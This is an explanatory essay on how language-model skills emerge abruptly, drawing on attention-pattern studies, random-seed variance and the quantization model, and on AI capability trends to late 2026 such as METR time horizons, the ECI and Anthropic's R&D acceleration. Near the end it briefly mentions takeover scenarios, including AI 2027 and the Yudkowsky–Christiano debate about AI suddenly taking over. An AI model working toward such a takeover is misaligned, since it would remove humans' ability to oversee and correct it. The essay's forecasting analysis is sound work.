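In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size, each from a different random start. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps for nearly all of it.

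In the simplest test, the model saw a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, which the model had to supply. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the right digit, which can take any value from 0 to 1. This probability stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned the skill, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at quite different times.

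Results were similar on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people was receiving something. Many runs never learned the last task, even at about the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Yet *PolyPythias* (2025), which extended the Pythia family to ten random starts at each of five sizes, found language modelling largely stable across starts. The instability seems to affect single skills rather than overall performance.

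These results rule out a pass mark as the whole explanation, but they do not prove that nothing improved before the jump. A thousand steps are only 0.7% of a run, but they cover about two billion tokens, and a gradual change within them would look like a jump. Early progress can also be hard to see on a graph of probability, where a rise from 0.01% to 1% looks flat even though it is a hundredfold improvement and lowers the loss on that token by 4.6. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports models that gradually built up useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. In grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described in *Grokking*, a small network memorises its training examples and only much later jumps from chance to perfect accuracy on new ones.

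### Learning where to look

Pythia models are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer predicts the next token by combining information from earlier tokens, and its attention heads set how much weight each one gets. Early in training, the weights are nearly equal. Copying a string requires a sparse pattern, in which nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens. One head attends to the previous token, and another attends to the token that came next the last time the same digits appeared.

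*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had already found that heads that copy in this way, called induction heads, form early in training, just as models suddenly get much better at using information in their prompts.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether such patterns cause the jump. They ran the last checkpoint before a skill appeared and the first one after it on the same prompt. They then copied the attention weights of 16 heads from the later model into the earlier one, changing nothing else. This closed most of the gap between the two models in the probability of the right answer, and copying fewer heads helped less. Apparently, the earlier model could already use the right tokens but did not yet attend to them.

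The copied weights came from a model that already had the skill, so the test does not offer a way to get a skill ahead of time. The researchers had also picked those 16 heads for their effect on that same prompt. In the largest models, however, the sets of heads for different copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as chance would predict, so the heads were not specific to one prompt.

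Ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers also built artificial tasks that have one. In one task, a small transformer sees a row of 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the original bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then fell sharply. The researchers examined one of these falls closely and found that it came when two attention heads began attending to the three bits that determine one output. The jump is in the loss itself, so it cannot come from plotting probabilities.

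Small changes to the task decided whether the model learned it at all within 10,000 steps:

| Old bits in the row | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 | learned, however many old bits mattered |
| 16 | learned when 3 bits mattered, almost no progress when 8 did |
| 32 | almost always failed, unless each new bit depended on one old bit or on all of them |

The number of possible patterns probably explains part of this, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8. It cannot explain all of it, because there are only 496 ways to choose 2 bits out of 32, and the model seems to have failed there too.

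In the second task, each cell in a row depended only on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, so the correct pattern was always simple. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. Longer rows brought longer plateaus and sharper drops, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length.

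Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain such plateaus with a simple model. Suppose that only one of T tokens matters, and that each token is a list of d numbers. Let w measure how well the model has learned what to do with the important token, and u how strongly its attention favours that token. Both start at zero. Early in training, their rates of change are approximately

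w′ = (1 + u)/τ and u′ = w/τ, where τ = T√d.

At first u doesn't grow, because w is zero. As w grows, u starts to grow too, which makes w grow faster. Both soon grow exponentially, like the number of neutrons in a chain reaction, until the model has learned the task.

The waiting time in this model is fairly predictable. In simulations, the plateau lengthened in proportion to T^0.99 and d^0.49, close to what the equations imply. Standard two-layer transformers also followed a power law, but with exponents of 0.80 and 1.29, so doubling d made the plateau about 145% longer, compared with 40% in the first model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the wait for an induction head in their own simplified setting grew with the square of the length of the text. A formula fitted to one kind of model may therefore predict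 the waiting time poorly in another.

The model's design also matters. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads helped on both artificial tasks. Replacing attention with MLP-Mixer, a different way of mixing tokens, made learning about ten times faster on the bit task but slower on the task with cells. When the amount of training is fixed, such a change can determine whether the model learns a skill at all.

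### The same size, but different results

Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so they can easily mistake luck for an effect of size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much luck matters by training small transformers from 200 random starts at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

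As the models got wider, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores zero. If 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average rises from 27% to 54%, although no run scores near 54%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing the score jump from 0% to 90%, a 46% chance of seeing no change, and a 12% chance of seeing it fall from 90% to 0%.

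An average score can therefore rise because successful runs get better or because more runs succeed. In the second case, anyone who will train only one model should forecast the probability of success rather than an expected score.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a graded measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. There was also a real threshold at three layers, or two attention heads per layer, where successful runs suddenly appeared. This threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a forecaster who trained many small models would have seen some successes before performance jumped in the typical run.

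Repeating this with large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomised some of their final parts 80 times. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the larger model reached roughly 25% or more. These scores mostly reflect whether a model has relearned to answer in the required format, a much narrower skill than knowing the answers.

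Larger models sometimes differed more from one another. In a test of English grammar, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. The training loss of these language models formed a single smooth cluster, so the split did not come from the kind of training failure that happens near the trainability boundary.

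### How abrupt parts can make a smooth whole

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how the training loss can fall smoothly while single skills appear abruptly. It assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which the model either has or lacks. Some skills help with far more predictions than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first. This is a version of the averaging argument, applied to skills instead of parts.

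Suppose skill k matters in proportion to k^−(a+1). After a model has learned the first n skills, the error left comes from all the others:

(n + 1)^−(a+1) + (n + 2)^−(a+1) + … ≈ n^−a / a.

The error, meaning the part of the loss that learning can remove, therefore falls roughly as n^−a. The rest of the loss remains because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

With a = 1, the second skill matters a quarter as much as the first, and the third a ninth as much. The results are:

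| Skills learned | Share of the original error left | Share of the remaining error that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 80 | 0.76% | 1.2% |

The error roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles. The steps get smaller relative to the remaining error, so the curve looks smoother as training continues, even though each skill is still learned abruptly.

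Real language models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 across six sizes of Pythia. If that is the value of a, doubling the number of skills removes less than 6% of the remaining error, and halving the error takes about 4,200 times as many skills. After the first thousand skills, the next one removes less than 0.01% of the remaining error. A skill that matters a great deal to users could therefore have no visible effect on the training loss.

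To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed this pattern, with a = 0.4. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate.

The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. Some tokens became much easier to predict at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. The quantization model can explain this if most predictions draw on several skills, but the model is then hard to refute, because it fits both sharp and gradual curves. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

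They also tried to find the skills directly, by grouping tokens that seemed to rely on the same parts of a small model. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicts 1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many other values of a.

Later work has found that a smooth loss curve can hide the learning of separate skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by how their loss changed over time separated the digit positions, but not the skill of carrying a 1. When they first split the loss by direction of change in the model's parameters, they found a group in which 97% of the examples involved carrying, compared with at most 51% in any group without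 the split. They also found groups for various grammatical constructions in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. However, their method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most, and every curve has such a point. The results are therefore better evidence that skills develop at different times than that each develops abruptly.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained an even smaller model on Shakespeare, one character at a time. As the model's output changed from fragments to real words, several vocabulary statistics shifted together, with no visible change in the loss curve. They call this a phase transition. Strictly, the term requires the change to become sharper in larger models, and a single small model cannot show whether it would.

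### Skills that depend on one another

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but many skills can be learned only after others. In the example with a = 1, suppose that skills 11 to 20 all require one missing prerequisite and appear as soon as the model learns it. The error then falls at once from 5.8% to 3.0% of its original value, instead of in ten steps. Shared prerequisites can therefore produce a jump even in an average over many skills.

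*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which a skill starts to develop once the skills before it have been learned. Under this model, the loss falls at the same rate with more parameters as with more training steps, whereas under the quantization model it falls faster with more parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* finds the domino prediction closer to published results, but does not claim that the model fully describes how language models improve.

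In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned simple tasks before the composite tasks that combine them. One simple task was putting a word in capitals, and one composite task was turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the composite task no earlier than its components. In three cases it learned the composite task before either component, so a skill that looks like a prerequisite to people is not always one for a model.

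Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the same order), though at different times. This fits the randomness that Baherwani and colleagues found. The tasks ranged from copying to multi-step arithmetic, and such large differences in difficulty probably outweigh luck. In the artificial bit task, where the outputs were about equally hard, different runs learned them in different orders.

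Prerequisites also matter in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If a model writes a fully correct program once in 100,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of containing no success, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, progress from one difficulty level to the next is a long plateau with almost no reward, followed by a rapid rise to mastery.

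*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a way off this plateau. The researchers first rewarded a model for the share of tests that its programs passed. Fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test, but the model had begun to learn. They then rewarded only full passes, and performance rose sharply. Rewarding partial success throughout worked less well because progress soon levelled off. The graded measure here changed what the model learned, not just how its progress looked, as in the dispute over emergent abilities.

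### Forecasting many skills and forecasting one

If the quantization model is roughly right, forecasters can estimate how fast skills will arrive without knowing which ones. Suppose that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill. The number of skills it learns then grows in proportion to

D^(1/(a+1)),

where D is the amount of training data. With a = 0.083, doubling the data gives about 1.9 times as many skills, provided that the model has room for them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of skills, since repeating a text does not add new rare ones.

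Predicting whether a particular skill will appear is much harder than predicting how many will. Suppose that each of 100 independent skills has a 10% chance of appearing in the next model. A forecaster can expect about 10 new skills, give or take 3, but can say only that any particular skill will probably not appear. If the skills shared prerequisites, the total would also be less certain.

Michaud and colleagues suggest using how often a skill would help predict the training text to forecast when a model will learn it. Errors in the estimated frequency carry over directly to the forecast, so if the skill is three times rarer than estimated, the model needs three times as much data as forecast. Researchers also usually identify these skills only after a model has learned them, and Liu and colleagues point out that the results often do not match anything people would recognise as a skill.

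Forecasts over a short period within one training run have done better. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, watched small models for an internal change known to come before a particular skill, then predicted a 300-step interval in which the skill would appear. The intervals were meant to contain the true step 90% of the time, and they did so in all 15 test runs. In two new settings, with the forecasting rule fixed in advance, they did so in 10 of 10 runs and 9 of 10.

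Howe also tested the method in an artificial language where the warning sign was useful in its own right. The sign appeared in all ten runs in which the model could not learn the skill. A stricter rule, which combined several parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Both rules require researchers to know in advance which skill to look for and how a model would carry it out. So far they have worked only in small models.

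## What AI capability trends showed up to late 2026

People forecasting the progress of the largest AI systems rely mostly on two overall trends. The first is in the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR estimates it from software tasks. The second is in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine the results of many benchmarks on a single scale.

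Up to late 2026, the ECI and the time horizon both rose faster than their earlier rates implied. If progress were steady, the ECI would rise by the same number of points each year and the time horizon would double at regular intervals. It is hard to say how much faster they rose, because the tests changed while the models improved.

### From human working time to a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

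ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human in minutes, a reflects the agent's ability, and b sets how much the odds of success fall each time t doubles. The agent has an even chance of success when the right-hand side is zero, so its time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

On the curve, an agent with a two-hour horizon and b = 0.6 has a 65% chance of success on one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its horizon.

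A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon succeeds on such tasks about 50% of the time overall, but its chances vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

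The human times come from people who are new to the problem, as a freelancer would be. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to replace two hours of that employee's work.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. The ECI gets around this by fitting many benchmarks together. Each AI model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s, and the expected score is

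1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

Epoch AI can then compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models took both. Suppose there are two benchmarks with s = 1 and three models whose capabilities are equally far apart:

| Model | Capability | Score on easy benchmark (D = 0) | Score on hard benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 50% |

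Progress appears to slow sharply on the easy benchmark and to speed up on the hard one, but the two steps are equal on the combined scale.

Those equal steps depend on the formula, so a different S-curve would space the models somewhat differently. The units are also arbitrary. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe this as a trade-off in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The ECI can cover many benchmarks because Epoch AI does not tie it to an outside measure such as human time, but its points are harder to interpret than hours.

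### Did progress speed up, or did the tasks change?

METR's original estimate, from models released between 2019 and early 2025, was that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the set of tasks, removing 15, adding 73 and changing 53 others. This gave 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 instead of 14 that take people eight hours or more. METR then estimated the doubling time again:

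| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top right figure still uses old estimates for the earliest models. The widely quoted doubling time of about four months corresponds to the 131 days in the row below it.

The doubling time therefore fell from 196 days to 131 for two reasons. Counting only models since 2023 shortens it to 165 days on the old tasks, and switching to the new tasks shortens it to 131. In doublings per year, the rate rises from 1.9 to 2.2 and then to 2.8, so the new tasks account for more than half of the increase. For models since 2024, the rate rises from 1.9 to 3.4 on the old tasks and to 4.1 on the new ones, so the new tasks account for only about a third of the increase.

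The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an older model, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for the more recent GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

A single forecast tests more cleanly whether the old trend persisted. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. If the horizon had kept doubling every 196 days, the best model nine months later would have reached about 158 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 320 minutes, one doubling or about 200 days ahead of the old trend. On the old tasks, the forecast is 147 minutes and the estimate is 289. The lead is nearly the same, so the change of tasks cannot explain it.

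The size of the lead is much less certain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the model could be anywhere from three weeks to fourteen months ahead of the forecast. On the old tasks, the interval was wide enough to include the forecast.

Shorter periods give even less stable results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt put the time horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought that much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

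In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimate again, from 131 days to 3.6 months, an increase in speed of roughly 20%. METR had meanwhile added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. In the January revision, changing the tasks alone had raised the estimated speed since 2023 by 26%, so the November figure is weak evidence of a further acceleration.

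### How far to trust the hours

METR needed new tasks because the models it tested had become too capable for the old ones. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra's forecast for the end of the year already looked too low in March.

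METR is also least certain how long people take on long tasks. For 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, it had only estimates of the human time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

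A constant error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people doesn't affect the doubling time. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is 2.3 times longer, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. At one doubling every four months, such an error shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, a task listed at 16 hours might take a typical professional 32. A rise from one hour to a listed 16 hours would then be five doublings instead of four, and progress would be 25% faster than it appears.

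Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty depends on human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily overall but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

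They checked their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the new curves predicted success better than the old ones on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost the same.

A flat stretch like this can make steady improvement look like a leap. Suppose an AI system's ability normally grows fast enough to double its horizon every four months. Getting from 2 minutes to 30 takes 3.9 doublings, or about 16 months. If each doubling in that range adds only a fifth of the usual difficulty, the system crosses it in about three months. A forecaster who saw only the horizon would report a large jump, although the system's ability grew at the same rate throughout.

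This undermines METR's trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch, so its chart may be a better record of ability than of task length in hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that there may be more flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than those in the current set.

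### A surprise worth half a year

The ECI does not depend on human times, so it is a useful second test. The record stood at 161 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 in November. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the trend predicted about 167 for November. The size of the surprise is

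(174 − 167) ÷ 14 = 0.5 years.

This calculation starts from the June record, which may have been above or below the trend. If it was 3 points below the trend, the surprise shrinks to 0.3 years. Errors in the scores matter about as much, because if each of the two scores is uncertain by 2 points, their difference is uncertain by 2.8 points, or 0.2 years. People are also more likely to do this calculation just after a record, which introduces some selection bias.

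One odd score probably doesn't explain the whole surprise, though. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to 169 before Fable 5.2 came out. About a week after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

A jump of half a year's progress is far too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a ten-year jump, or a score 140 points above the trend. But the record rose 13 points in five months, a rate of 31 points a year, and this faster pace may last.

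### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a change of slope comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company is improving its Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

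Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's comparison of Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

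The choice of method matters as much as the noise in the scores. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

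METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which would have been an obvious alternative explanation. But it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. At least two of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic removed from the public version.

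Anthropic could remove any confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

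Even so, the estimate surprised people who had expected rapid progress. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

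METR's estimate could be wrong, so a forecaster should not replace the 4% with certainty. Suppose METR is ten times as likely to report a figure this high if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as it is if the speed-up is smaller. A forecaster who started at 4% should then move to 29%, a big change that still leaves a smaller speed-up more likely. Getting past 50% would take stronger evidence or a reason to think that the old model was badly wrong.

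Mowshowitz says he found the result unsurprising, and notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model but reached no firm conclusion. A high current rate does not establish whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

### A step at Mythos, or a change of slope

In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of models above Opus, its previous top class. Anthropic's faster progress could be a one-time jump at the introduction of Mythos or a lasting increase in the rate of improvement.

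These readings are hard to tell apart over a short period. METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, compared with about 15 before. Suppose the index gains 29 points in the first year after the change:

| Explanation | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| One-time step | 14 from the step, 15 from the old slope | 15 |
| Step and steeper slope | 5 from the step, 24 from the new slope | 24 |
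| Steeper slope only | 29 from the new slope | 29 |

All three explanations fit the first year equally well. In the second year, the gap between the first and third explanations' predictions grows by only slightly more than a point a month, so noise in the scores could hide it for some time.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's report rule this out, because they keep improving at the faster rate. AI Impacts waits for this kind of second surprise before it starts a new trend. However, there are few of these extra data points, and they come from Anthropic's own index.

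In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted METR's chart in several ways and preferred a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which fitted the data quite well. The ratio was 1.69 if the steeper slope began ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to allow time for its use in research to have an effect. As dprkay points out, Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 that it is hard not to assume a jump. But the error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

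For the Claude models other than Mythos, dprkay's trend line rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the line for Mythos itself. The two lines would soon meet if both continued, so at least one of these rates has to change. The smaller models may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on Mythos's output. That progress is real, but it would slow once they caught up.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), accepts that the slope changed but doubts the usual explanation. The ECI record started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry's overall rate did not double twice. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

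This explanation fits the timing of both changes and doesn't require AI to have helped much with research. It fits less well with METR's view that AI causes most of the current acceleration, but METR based that view partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. If the acceleration is a late gain from a new training method, progress need not speed up any further, whereas AI's help with research could grow as the models improve.

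### Work that is harder to check

The evidence for all these trends comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models directly on such tasks. Epoch AI did not find an acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed an acceleration there.

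Company data suggest that AI is much less reliable on everyday research than some projections imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from ECI scores with horizons based on AI agents' success at real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

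Using an 80% success threshold may exaggerate the gap. Task length may affect success less in real work than in METR's tasks, because many other things can go wrong. The success curve for real work would then be flatter. If its slope b were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 1/25 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/5. Two sets of tasks with these slopes and the same 50% horizon would therefore have 80% horizons that differ by a factor of five.

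Even allowing for this, the gap seems large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours. By May, METR's estimates for the best public models had already reached the 16-hour limit. If OpenAI's October models would have done at least as well as those models on METR's tasks, the gap at 50% is at least fivefold.

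OpenAI's figure for the same kind of task was 23% in March, and it doubled to 46% in seven months. In METR's data, the four- to sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a b between about 0.54 and 0.69. If OpenAI's tasks have a similar b, the rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to 1.5 to 2 doublings of the horizon, or one every 3.6 to 4.6 months. On that assumption, models performed at a much lower level on real research tasks than on METR's tests but improved at about the same rate.

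Naam reads OpenAI's data differently. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap was widening. Both results could be right, since they cover different periods and reliability levels. Agents may get better at tasks they used to fail without becoming dependable on tasks they usually complete. The slower trend is the relevant one for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

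The tasks may also have changed. Researchers tend to give better agents harder work, which would hold down the success rate and hide some of the progress. They may also learn which tasks suit the agents and stop assigning the rest, which would raise the success rate and exaggerate the progress. OpenAI's average covers very different kinds of work, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

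METR has found the same weakness in its own research. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic tests. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, in which the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at it, across a broad range of economically useful tasks. For such work, a longer time horizon on software is little help in predicting which jobs AI will be able to do next.

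METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The result on test design is only pass-or-fail. If the same judges graded each new model's tests on a scale, the scores would show whether judgment is improving as steadily as programming.

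## Whether general intelligence or self-improving AI is an exception

By late 2026 AI progress had sped up, but neither overall trend had jumped ten years ahead. Some researchers still expect a much larger jump, because they think intelligence is unlike ships, engines or superconductors. They point to the gap between apes and humans, the chance that one insight makes general intelligence possible, and the feedback that begins when AI systems help to improve AI.

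In the best-known debate on these arguments, in late 2021, Paul Christiano argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano expects slightly worse versions of any powerful AI to come first. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that he predicted world output, which then doubled about every 25 years, would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary growth until AI suddenly took over. The two were closer than their arguments suggest, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

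### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's first argument goes roughly like this:

1. Chimpanzee and human brains share most of their design, and only about seven million years of evolution separate them.
2. Humans build cities and spacecraft, and chimpanzees do nothing remotely similar.
3. Somewhere between the two, then, small improvements in a brain bring enormous gains in power.
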